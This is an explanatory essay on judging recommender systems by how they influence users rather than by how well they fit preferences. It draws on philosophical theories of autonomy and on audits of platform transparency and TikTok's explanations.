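# Judging recommender systems by how they influence users instead of by how well they fit preferences

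## What is wrong with ranking by user preferences, and what is the procedural alternative?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next song, or the products at the top of a shop's page. Unlike a search engine, it can offer items nobody asked for. People who build and study these systems usually judge them by how well their selections fit users' preferences. But users get some of those preferences from what they see on the platform, so a recommender partly creates the standard used to judge it. Some researchers have therefore looked for a standard that applies to the influence itself. One such standard requires the influence to be transparent, reversible by the user, responsive to the user's reasons, and under the user's control.

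### How a recommender ranks items

Most commercial recommenders follow similar steps, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), several of whom work on large recommenders, describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. A moderation process first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, crude filter cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model then scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items go to the user. Many systems add a last pass that compares the items with one another, so that the feed does not consist of ten posts on one topic. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe scoring in much the same way, so the outline still seems current.

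The score is where preferences come in. For each candidate the model estimates how likely this user is to respond in various ways, for instance by clicking, commenting, sharing or watching to the end. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a click × probability of a click) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The sum may also include other signals, such as the credibility of the source. In an invented example, a user will click on a calm post with probability 0.30 and comment on it with probability 0.01. For an angry post, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05. If a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10, the calm post scores 0.40 and the angry post scores 0.70, so the angry post ranks first. If a comment also has weight 1, the scores are 0.31 and 0.25, and the calm post ranks first. The order changes for the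 same user because someone at the company changed a weight.

A recommender's ranking target is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. Stray and colleagues report that most recommenders have some form of engagement at their core. They define engagement as behaviours that arise in ordinary use of the platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, though this assumption can be wrong.

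### Clicks, ratings and survey answers

A recommender that targets preferences ranks items by how well they are likely to do on some record of what users like. The easiest record to collect is behaviour. Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that if a person chooses one option over another, the choice counts as evidence that she prefers it. Clicks and viewing time are evidence of this kind, and platforms have enormous amounts of it. Ratings, such as a thumbs up or stars, come closer to stated preference, which is what people report when asked. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, write that industry has largely dropped systems built on ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That reason is odd if the aim was to find out what people prefer, because it assumes that behaviour is the better evidence.

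Surveys are the third option. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube has asked viewers to evaluate earlier recommendations. Only a small fraction of users see these questions, so a company may train a model to predict users' answers from their behaviour, then rank items by the predicted answers. Stray and colleagues call this common in industry and a promising way to bring recommenders closer to human values. They add that the predictions are also proxies, and that someone has to keep checking them against real answers.

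Behavior and survey answers are both flawed records of what people prefer. Many people complain about the tone of online argument but still engage with outrage. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) uses this case to distinguish revealed preferences from considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Survey answers shift with the wording of the question and with the respondent's wish to look good. Franklin and colleagues point to a more basic obstacle, based on a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who sees only what a person does cannot work out both what she prefers and how rational she is without making some normative assumption. For example, a man who watches videos until three in the morning may love videos or may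 be bad at stopping, and his behavior alone doesn't settle which.

Better data or better assumptions might reduce these measurement faults. But the objection that motivates the procedural approach would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

### The endogeneity problem

Suppose a platform can measure a user's values exactly, on a scale from 0 to 10. At the start, she values a calm post at 6 and an angry post at 4. Ten weeks of calm posts would leave her values unchanged, while ten weeks of angry posts would lead her to value a calm post at 3 and an angry post at 8. Which feed serves her better?

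| | By her starting values | By the values each feed leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Calm feed | 6 | 6 |
| Angry feed | 4 | 8 |

The calm feed is two points better than the angry feed by the values she began with, but two points worse by the values she ends up with. Both columns are correct records of what she prefers, and the preference data doesn't determine which column should count. This is the endogeneity problem. The system has partly produced the standard used to judge it, so a good score may show only that it changed the user.

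A controlled experiment does not help. Suppose the company randomly assigns users to the two feeds and surveys them after ten weeks. The angry group reports satisfaction of 8 and the calm group reports 6. The experiment is sound and the answers are honest. The angry feed did cause the higher score, but it did so by changing what users compared the posts with.

Her starting values don't always deserve priority over her later ones, even if the angry feed seems to have corrupted her. If the 6 stood for pop songs she already knows and the 4 for string quartets, and ten weeks of quartets brought her to value quartets at 8 and the old songs at 3, most people would call the change an education. Starting values also depend on what a user saw before joining. A user who joins after ten angry weeks on another platform starts at 3 and 8, and a recommender that deferred to those values would keep her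 there.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of sequential decisions has one fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state" (her preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI system's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The choice between the calm and angry feeds is normatively ambiguous because the best policy is to show calm posts forever by the values 6 and 4, but to show angry ones forever by the values 3 and 8.

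Carroll and colleagues' own example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. He rates each exposure at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system scores every step by his initial values, it should never expose him. If it scores each step by the values he holds at that moment, the first exposure counts as −100 and every later one as +100, so over more than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained on clicks by reinforcement learning (trial and error over many interactions) follows this second rule, though nobody chose it, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. They also generalize the point about quartets. The same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems welcome, so the formal structure may not determine whether the influence is acceptable.

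Moment-by-moment scoring adds another arbitrary choice, the number of weeks to count. Suppose the user's value for angry posts climbs evenly from 4 in the first week to 8 in the tenth. The angry feed's ten weekly scores then average 6, the same as the calm feed's. An analyst who added up the scores after nine weeks would recommend the calm feed, and one who waited for an eleventh week would recommend the angry one.

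Even if no one intends it, a system trained to do well over a long period gains from steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and it predicts better when users become more predictable, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out. Shortening the period removes part of that incentive, but even systems trained for short-term results can cause systematic preference shifts that nobody wants, according to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021).

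The arithmetic is much more certain than the size of the effect real feeds have on users' tastes. Stray and colleagues reviewed the research and found mixed evidence on polarisation and poor evidence on radicalisation, mainly because the studies could not isolate what the recommender had caused. In some simulations, feedback loops narrow what users see, but studies of news personalisation have not found that it selects less diverse news than human editors do. A sceptic may fairly say that a swing from 4 to 8 in ten weeks is larger than any that researchers have shown. But even with smaller swings, the problem arises whenever someone reads a satisfaction score without knowing how much of it the system produced, which is normal at present.

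### A better theory of welfare, or a test of the influence

One response is to keep judging recommenders by the good they do, but to get clearer about what the good is. Donal Khosrowi and Lukas Beck (2026) argue for this in *Like It or Not*. They observe that recommenders are usually said to estimate what users prefer and then recommend good items. This implies a moral justification on which outcomes are better when people's welfare is higher, and welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Khosrowi and Beck think the justification is defective as it stands, because research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They also doubt that recommenders use genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare at all. They propose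 an interdisciplinary research programme, so far only in outline, to give the field coherent foundations in the theory of welfare.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) shows how a welfare standard might work in systems that suggest places to go and ways to get there. Such a system would estimate a suggestion's net benefit to the individual before making it. If the benefit is doubtful or probably negative, the system would either make no suggestion and let the person choose for herself, or offer something more conservative. A system that maximises clicks has no equivalent to this sensible restraint.

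A welfare theory could settle the case of the two feeds if it supplied a standard of benefit that does not change with the user's values. If chronic anger is bad for people whatever they come to think of it, for instance, the 8 in the table counts for little. But the designer must then commit to a view of what is good for users and be ready to overrule a user who disagrees. Milder theories avoid this but are less able to settle the case. Considered preferences, for example, exclude the effects of ignorance and weakness of will, but a well-informed and fully self-controlled person may still like angry posts better after ten weeks. Franklin and colleagues raise the related difficulty that any rule about which idealised preferences count, such as those formed calmly or with full information, is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people believe their truest wants show up in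 heated moments.

The procedural response sets requirements, called procedural conditions, on how a preference or choice arose, whatever its content. Franklin and colleagues introduce a similar idea, "preference-change preferences", which are people's preferences about how their preferences form. For example, a person may be glad to acquire a taste through practice but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal cues. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

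In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply the idea using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. They let a system pursue its estimate of a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person. One limit, bounded influence, caps how far and how fast her preferences may move away from where they would have gone under a baseline policy chosen for comparison. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that at the end of the period she should not wish things had gone differently. A tight enough cap would stop the angry feed, but the endorsement test would allow it, because by her final values a switch to calm posts would be a loss. The endorsement test therefore brings back the endogeneity problem. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that further normative commitments are needed to decide which changes count as improvements.

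### The four conditions

The procedural standard combines transparency, reversibility, responsiveness to reasons and control, and draws on philosophical accounts of what makes a person's choices her own. A first, rough version of its conditions follows.

An influence is *transparent* when the user can find out that it is happening, how it works and what it is for. A bookseller makes the influence of the table by the door transparent by putting up a sign saying that publishers pay for it. A video app would do the same by telling a viewer that it recommended a clip because she watched three like it and because such clips keep people watching.

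An influence is *reversible* when the user can undo its effects with reasonable effort. Suppose a father plays nursery songs to his daughter for a month, and his music service begins to recommend little else. He deletes that month from his history, and his old recommendations return. This resets the system state, which is whatever the recommender has stored or learned about him. Deleting history doesn't reset the user state, which consists of his own tastes, beliefs and habits and the accounts he follows. If a month of watching videos late at night has taught him to stay up until two, he will still have that habit after he deletes the videos from his history.

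An influence is *responsive to the user's reasons* when it works through her ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and to act on them. A travel site that shows the prices and arrival times of a slow train and a fast one side by side gives the traveller considerations to weigh. An episode that starts automatically at one in the morning, five seconds after the previous one ended, influences the viewer mainly by starting before she has thought about whether to watch it.

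A user has *control* when she can change what the recommender shows her and the change has the effect she intended. For example, a runner with a torn ligament presses "not interested" on marathon videos, and they stop appearing. Stray and colleagues define control a little more broadly, to include choosing how much personalisation to have and understanding the process behind the feed, so their definition already includes some transparency. They also warn that feeling in control is different from having control, since the runner may feel reassured even if the button does nothing.

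The angry posts and the string quartets show why the four conditions are attractive. The preference scores in the two stories are identical, so no rule based only on the scores can distinguish them. But the histories may differ. Perhaps the listener signed up for a course in chamber music, knew why each piece came next and could have stopped in any week, while the reader of angry posts did not know that the platform ranked posts by comments and pressed "show fewer" several times to no effect. An observer could then object to how the platform influenced the reader without claiming that anger is worse than music. By the same conditions, if the platform had recommended the quartets covertly and the listener could not get rid of them, the improvement in her taste would not excuse the method.

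Whether the standard is usable depends on three questions. The first is whether each condition can be measured. Checking that a delete button empties a history is easy, but checking that a feed leaves people able to act on their reasons is much harder. The second is whether the four conditions together can replace a ranking target. A feed has to put something first, and one in random order might satisfy all four conditions and still be useless. The third is whether the conditions avoid the endogeneity problem, since years of scrolling may have shaped what a user considers a good reason and how much control she thinks is worth having.

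## Which accounts of autonomy do the conditions come from?

The four conditions come from a long philosophical debate about personal autonomy, or self-government. Much of that debate is about when a desire counts as a person's own. After ten weeks on the angry feed, the reader in the earlier example certainly wants angry posts. It is harder to say whether that desire is hers in a sense that others should respect, and philosophers have proposed several tests for this.

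### Wanting to want something

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker wants a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, and may also want to be rid of the craving, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

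Frankfurt compared two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. Siding with that desire makes it more truly his own, and the craving that defeats it becomes something like an outside force. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his own, even though he could not have resisted it. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) object in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that Frankfurt's view may count even the unwilling addict as autonomous. Their objection fits the willing addict instead, because the unwilling one is Frankfurt's standard case of a person estranged from what he does.

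By this test, the reader's taste for angry posts is her own if she is content to have it. If she opens the app every night wishing she didn't want to, she resembles the unwilling addict. The test depends only on how her desires relate to one another at one time, and Frankfurt held that how she came to have them makes no difference.

### When someone else planted the endorsement

Marilyn Friedman criticized this neglect of history in "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self" (1986). People acquire their second-order attitudes from parents, churches and advertisers just as they acquire their first-order ones, so it is unclear why the second-order attitudes should have special authority. For example, a woman whose family taught her that good wives do not want careers might want one and disapprove of herself for wanting it. Frankfurt's test would count her disapproval as her own and her ambition as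 external to her, even though her family instilled the disapproval.

Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth, which Bonicalzi and colleagues cite, shows the problem more clearly. Ann is a philosopher who works all day every day because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean, who wants more publications, hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up, reflects, and wholeheartedly endorses her new devotion to work. Her desires now have the same structure as Ann's, so any test based only on structure must give the same result for both women. According to Bonicalzi and colleagues, defenders of such tests usually accept this. Most other people find it hard to believe that Beth is governing herself.

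Gerald Dworkin had proposed a remedy in the 1970s, before Friedman's paper. He defined autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. Authenticity is roughly Frankfurt's endorsement, and procedural independence means that nobody has subverted the reflection that produced the endorsement. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin explained that the task is to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties, such as hypnotic suggestion and subliminal messages, from influences that improve them. A logic teacher changes what her students believe and want, but unlike Beth's brainwashers, she does it by making them better at judging arguments, including her own.

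Dworkin saw that this separation must not be arbitrary, but he did not give a full rule for making it. This matters for recommenders because their influence can be harder to classify than hypnosis. An autoplay timer, or a feed that learns which headlines a tired person opens, falls somewhere between hypnosis and teaching. Bonicalzi and colleagues raise the same difficulty for every account that makes autonomy depend on causal history, because each needs a principled way to distinguish causes that defeat autonomy from the ordinary causes of behaviour.

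By 1988 Dworkin had also stopped thinking that a person must identify with the desires she acts on to be autonomous. He now defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. His later account therefore focuses on a lasting ability rather than on particular desires. A music service might leave a listener happy with every song she hears and still, over several years, make her less able to work out what she likes without it. Nothing would be wrong by Frankfurt's test, but on Dworkin's later account she may have lost some of the capacity that makes her autonomous.

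### Looking back at how the desire arose

In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it developed. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that blocks self-reflection, such as hypnosis or certain drugs. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

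In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman replaced the test of resistance with one of alienation. A desire is not autonomous if, when a person reflects on it in light of how it arose, she feels and judges that she must repudiate it because it has no acceptable place in the story of her life. Otherwise it is autonomous, provided she is competent to form and act on intentions and nothing has distorted her reflection. The change affects a man whose parents forced him through years of piano lessons and who now loves to play. Although he resisted every step as a child, his love of music can count as his own under the new test if he knows the whole history and feels no wish to disown the result. The new test is also easier to meet than Frankfurt's, because someone can accept a desire as part of herself without being pleased about it.

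To apply Christman's test to the reader of angry posts, someone could show her that the platform ranked posts by the comments they attracted, that she pressed "show fewer" several times to no effect, and that her value for an angry post rose from 4 to 8 over the same weeks. She might be appalled and want to be rid of the taste, in which case it would fail the test. It would pass if she didn't mind this history and was glad the posts had got her interested in politics. The result depends on her response to the history rather than on any view about anger.

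Two features of Christman's test limit how far it supports the procedural standard. The test is hypothetical, so a person can pass without ever learning what shaped her, and a covert influence leaves her autonomous if she would not have minded it. Christman's account therefore supports transparency mainly because nobody can apply the test without knowing the history. The result may also depend on how someone describes that history. "We showed you posts that people like you discuss" and "we showed you posts that made people like you furious, because fury sells advertising" could both be true of the same ten weeks, and she might accept the first description and reject the second. Christman requires an adequate description, but this still leaves considerable discretion to whoever writes it.

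### The deferential wife

All these accounts are procedural, meaning that they restrict how a desire arises or how a person relates to it, but not what the desire is for. Other philosophers think such accounts count too many desires as autonomous. Their best-known example comes from Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). A wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his job, and she considers her own friendships unimportant by comparison. Nobody threatens her. She believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role, and she is happy. If she also reflects on how her upbringing produced this belief and feels no alienation, she seems to pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's.

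Natalie Stoljar, in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), argued that procedural accounts cannot explain the widespread sense that such a woman is not autonomous. Stoljar attributes the woman's lack of autonomy to the content of her preferences, which come from false and oppressive norms about what women are for. Paul Benson's "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994) argues instead that an autonomous person must regard herself as fit to answer for what she does. A woman who thinks her own wishes do not count when they conflict with her husband's may not see herself that way. Both accounts are substantive because they restrict what an autonomous person can want or how she can regard herself, although Benson's excludes fewer ways of life.

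Other critics favor relational accounts, on which autonomy depends partly on social circumstances, such as whether the wife could support herself if she left. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that the usual criteria focus too much on the individual and neglect a person's real opportunities, though they do not develop the point at length. Tiribelli (2023), in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, adopts a relational account for systems that give health advice, and requires social recognition as well as authenticity.

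Christman and other proceduralists reply that ruling out preferences because of their content invites paternalism. If the wife's wishes are not her own, a well-meaning official seems to have a reason to discount them. The same goes for a nun who has vowed obedience or a soldier who wants to follow orders. The worry is practical for a recommender, because someone at the company would have to list the tastes that do not count and apply that list to a very large number of strangers. Substantive theorists have a fair answer to part of this. Judging that a desire is not autonomous does not by itself permit anyone to override it, and one could respond to the wife by giving her more options and more money of her own. But a ranking system can only change what she sees, so if it judges that her preferences are not autonomous, it has few other ways to respond than acting against them.

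Lara and del Valle (2026), in *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, try to keep the procedural position while admitting that it is not neutral, since any account of good deliberation assumes something about how a rational person thinks. They would build into a recommender only the conditions under which a preference counts as the user's own, and no view about which preferences she should end up with. These conditions include that she has examined the preference, that it responds to evidence and that it survives a comparison with alternatives.

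This is probably the best version of the proceduralist reply, but it excludes more than Lara and del Valle suggest. A man who uses a music app only for hymns, and whose faith forbids him to sample anything else, will fail the comparison with alternatives because of what he believes. A deferential wife who explains her reasons calmly and has considered other lives will pass. If her feed consists of advice on keeping a husband comfortable, and the platform explains the feed accurately and lets her change it, the four conditions give no ground for complaint, so any objection has to rest on something else.

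### From a theory of autonomy to a design requirement

People who write about recommenders have mostly favored procedural accounts of autonomy. Del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, divide procedural autonomy into competence and authenticity, as does Christman's later account. They then use Value Sensitive Design, a method for identifying how a technology affects human values and building in protections. They present the results as a value hierarchy, with a general value at the top, norms that express it below, and specific design requirements at the bottom.

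One of their requirements is that users should be able to see the profile the system has stored about them, in a form they understand, and change any characteristic they do not identify with.

1. Value: the user's personal autonomy.
2. Component: authenticity, which means that the desires she acts on are her own.
3. Norm: the system should not steer her by a description of herself that she would reject.
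4. Requirement: she can open her profile, understand it and correct it.

Del Valle and Lara supply the value, its components and the requirement. The norm in the third line and the placement of the requirement under authenticity are reconstructions, and another designer could connect the value to the requirement differently. Such variation is normal for the method. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, explains that the steps between layers are translations, not deductions. Its sample requirements for autonomy include showing people the available options and the pros and cons of each, which fits competence better than authenticity. A designer who had read Christman might want, for example, a dated record of how the profile and the feed changed together, since a profile alone contains no history.

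The result also depends on who does the translating. *Project HERMES*, from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes workshops on recommender design that used a similar hierarchy. Developers favoured values they could implement, such as transparency, accuracy and explainability, and often struggled with wider social concerns. The same bias could easily affect the four conditions, because an explanation panel or an edit button is easier to specify than a way to protect a person's ability to reflect.

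### Control, explanation and self-knowledge

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the fullest argument from Frankfurt's account to particular features of a recommender. Brown examines two dimensions of authenticity, without claiming they are the only ones. Volitional alignment means a person acts on desires she reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means she knows which desires those are, or knows enough about herself to form good ones.

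Brown argues that current recommenders do badly on volitional alignment because they rely on behaviour, which is as poor a guide to what people endorse as it is to what they prefer. Brown proposes that platforms ask users instead, by surveying them about what they want from a feed, letting them plug in a ranking service from another provider, or letting them tell a conversational system what to change.

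Brown also draws on an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Although they weren't paid to, 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. Dworkin uses the similar example of Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. The experiment is good evidence that many people want to spend less time on their phones than they do, but it doesn't show which posts they would rather have seen in the time that remained.

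Self-understanding gives transparency a purpose that it lacks in Frankfurt's account. Brown gives the hypothetical example of Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and she cuts down contact with her relatives to change that. The platform actually chose the posts because of the London neighbourhood where she lives. Her new resolution is sincere and she endorses it on reflection, so it passes Frankfurt's test, but Brown objects that she based it on a false belief about why she saw those posts. An explanation that mentioned "users like you" would not have helped, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her address.

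The Farah case moves Brown's account beyond Frankfurt's and closer to Christman's. If a mistake about where a recommendation came from can undermine a user's endorsement, then the history of the endorsement matters. Brown does not say how much of that history matters, or whether a user who knew the true cause and liked the result would still have a complaint.

Brown also finds that two of the four conditions, control and self-understanding, can conflict. The journalist Ellie House describes how Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories about lesbian and bisexual characters and a "sapphic" playlist before she realised that she was bisexual. A system that played only what she asked for would probably never have prompted the thought. Brown suggests building controls that keep comparing users with one another but show the comparison openly. For instance, the system could tell a user that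 she often engages with posts popular in a certain group and ask whether she wants more of them. This might work, but it means that a user with complete control could be worse off than one with somewhat less.

Lara and del Valle would go further and have the system question its user. In their hypothetical example, a man asks for a film, and the system first lists the preferences it has inferred from his past choices, such as a liking for philosophically rich films over easy entertainment. He objects that he also enjoys action and visual effects. The system adds this, points out that the two preferences conflict, and asks him to rank them. He can therefore see his profile and correct it, and he has a reason to think about it. However, Lara and del Valle report no trial of the system, and they concede that many people may not want to be questioned before a film.

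### Threats to reflection and threats to reasoning

Responsiveness to reasons, the condition that Frankfurt's successors develop least, comes from Bonicalzi and colleagues. They contrast reflective endorsement with a rival family of views, including that of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), on which an autonomous agent understands the relevant reasons for acting and can govern her actions by them. The evil tyrant who endorses his own cruelty because he grew up with nothing else meets Frankfurt's condition, but he may fail a reasons-based one because he cannot recognise considerations that plainly bear on what he is doing.

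Bonicalzi and colleagues draw on both families of views to name three threats from recommenders. Manipulation and deception can damage both endorsement and reasoning, as when a system exploits a known weakness to get someone to buy something she would have refused after a moment's thought. Recommenders can also reshape a user's identity. A system sorts people into categories and then shows each person more of her category, so that someone who once read the occasional story about crime comes to think of herself as a follower of crime news. This threatens endorsement, because the self that endorses has changed. Finally, recommenders can weaken knowledge and critical thinking by spreading misinformation or by showing people so much of the same thing that they get little practice with opposing views. This threatens their responsiveness to reasons. As evidence for this last threat, Bonicalzi and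 colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of Facebook users, who saw and shared far more material that matched their politics than material from the other side. But that comparison cannot isolate the recommender's effect, because users' friends and their own choices also affect what appears in the feed.

They are concerned about systems that override what users want, particularly by bypassing reflection, and do not treat every influence as a threat. Research in psychology suggests that surroundings and other people shape everyone's choices, so independence from all influence is not a sensible standard. A recommender may even help by filtering out options that would overwhelm a person with limited time.

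Their paper also distinguishes descriptive from normative autonomy, which gives transparency and control a separate source. Descriptive autonomy is a set of capacities that a person has or lacks. Normative autonomy is her right to be treated as someone who makes her own decisions. A shop that designs a misleading countdown timer violates this right by trying to deceive its customers, even when an experienced customer spots the trick and is not influenced. That customer would pass Frankfurt's and Christman's tests. An auditor could therefore object to a deceptive design without first showing that it changed anyone's desires, which is hard to measure.

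Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes measuring the person instead, and takes the idea of autonomy from self-determination theory, which treats it as a basic psychological need. Researchers in that tradition use a questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, with scales for acting in line with one's values, taking an interest in one's own experience and resisting outside control. Varshney would give it to a recommender's users and treat their combined scores as a measure of how well the system respects autonomy. Engineers would find a number useful, but the scores reflect only how people see themselves at the time. Beth, the morning after she was brainwashed, would presumably score as high as Ann on acting in line with her values.

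### What each account supports

In the table, "direct" means that the condition follows from the account's central requirement. "Indirect" means that the condition helps someone meet the requirement, or helps others check whether she has met it.

| Account | Transparency | Reversibility | Responsiveness to reasons | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Indirect | None | None | Direct |
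| Procedural independence and critical reflection (Dworkin) | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |
| Non-alienation from a desire's history (Christman) | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | None |
| Reasons-responsiveness (Fischer and Ravizza) | Indirect | None | Direct | Indirect |
| Substantive accounts (Benson, Stoljar) | None | None | Indirect | Indirect |
| Autonomy as a right to decide for oneself | Direct | None | Indirect | Direct |

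When philosophers write about control, they usually mean a person's control over her own conduct, while the fourth condition concerns her control over a feed. Settings and buttons support control over her conduct only to the extent that they help her act on what she endorses or has reason to do.

Reversibility has the weakest support of the conditions. Dworkin comes closest to requiring it, because his later account includes the capacity to try to change one's preferences. A person who felt alienated in Christman's sense would also often want to undo what had happened to her. But neither philosopher requires that she be able to succeed. The literature on recommenders doesn't treat reversibility as a separate condition either. Lara and del Valle mention letting users reset a system to its default values, but only as one of several ways to give them more control.

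There is good reason for this neglect of reversibility, because whether a person can undo an influence doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. A woman who learns to read as an adult cannot go back to seeing print as meaningless marks, but nobody thinks she is less autonomous for it. A hypnotist's suggestion is still an intrusion even if it wears off within hours.

The better argument for reversibility is that it reduces the harm from mistakes. Christman's test depends on how a person would react to a history that she usually does not know, so a platform that has to act now can only guess. A wrong guess does her less harm if she can still undo the effects. Reversibility is therefore most valuable where the other conditions are hardest to check, but it protects only users who still want to go back after the change.

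## Can transparency be tested, and does it change the influence?

Anyone can open an app and see whether it explains its recommendations, so transparency looks like the easiest of the four conditions to check. It is harder to find out whether the explanation is true and whether it helps. A platform can also disclose some things and not others. In the earlier example of the reader who got ten weeks of angry posts, the platform could have told her four different things.

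| What the platform discloses | What it might tell her |
|---|---|
| That it ranks posts | "Suggested for you" |
| What the ranking maximises | "We put first the posts you are most likely to click or comment on, and a comment counts ten times as much as a click." |
| Why she is seeing this post | "You commented on similar posts." |
| How the feed is changing her | "After ten weeks of this feed, readers value angry posts about twice as highly as before." |

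### What platforms explain now

In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for what they call transparency cues, meaning labels, menus and notices that tell users something about ranking, advertising or moderation. Of the 210 cues they recorded, 46 percent mainly disclosed an item's source or type, 41 percent gave a reason for showing it, and 13 percent described how the system works. Many cues are hard to find. Only 10 of the 114 cues about recommendations appeared alongside the recommendation itself. Across all the cues, users typically needed two taps to reach an explanation in a menu, four to reach one in the settings and five to reach a policy page. Guo and Wei treat their counts as a snapshot, because platforms show different interfaces to different users and change them often.

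A platform could explain what its ranking maximises in a short notice that is the same for every user. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes companies tuning their feeds to maximise outcomes such as session length and engagement. A notice that the feed shows "relevant" posts would not reveal these goals. A list of the ranking signals would also be incomplete without their weights, which can determine whether an angry post appears above a calm one.

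Guo and Wei have no category for how a feed changes its reader. The closest they looked for was a statement of what a control will do, such as how long "see less" will last, and only 19 of the 210 cues included one. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed something closer, a "Data Diary" that logs how a user's searches, follows and skips have altered what she is shown. She could learn from it that her comments in March brought more angry posts in April, but not whether those posts had made her angrier.

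A platform could not easily tell her that either. To know how the feed had changed her, it would need to know what she would be like now if she had seen something else. It could randomly assign users to different feeds and publish the average difference, as in the last row of the table. That would be worth knowing, but the average might not apply to her.

### Does the stated reason match what moved the ranking?

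A fidelity test checks whether the reason a platform gives for showing an item is what actually moved it up the ranking. In the earlier example, the angry post scored 0.70 and the calm one 0.40. Suppose the app explains the angry post by telling the reader, "You clicked on similar posts," which is true. If the system ignored her past clicks, the estimated probability that she clicks on the post might fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Its score would then be 0.60, and it would still rank first. If the system ignored her past comments instead, the estimated probability that she comments might fall from 0.05 to 0.01. The score would then be 0.30, and the calm post would rank first. Her past comments put the angry post on top, so the explanation fails the test even though it is true.

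An explanation of a recommendation can go wrong by citing a factor that made no difference or by omitting one that did. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) counts both as failures of accuracy. An engineer inside the company could check for both by removing one input at a time and ranking the posts again. Outsiders can't do that, so they usually look for stated reasons that could not be true.

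Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, audited the explanations that TikTok attaches to some of its recommended videos. They used sockpuppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Some accounts liked, shared or followed, and some did none of these. Because the researchers controlled the accounts, they could compare each explanation with what the account had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

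The 34 percent figure counts only one false reason, so it is not the overall error rate of TikTok's explanations. It leaves out other false reasons, as well as true statements that had nothing to do with the ranking. Mousavi and colleagues also found that the explanations always included a generic reason, such as "This video is popular in your country." Some of these generic reasons may be accurate. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, found that only about 30 to 50 percent of videos were personalised to the user's interests and behaviour, according to a summary by Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. For many of the other videos, a generic reason would be more accurate than a personal one.

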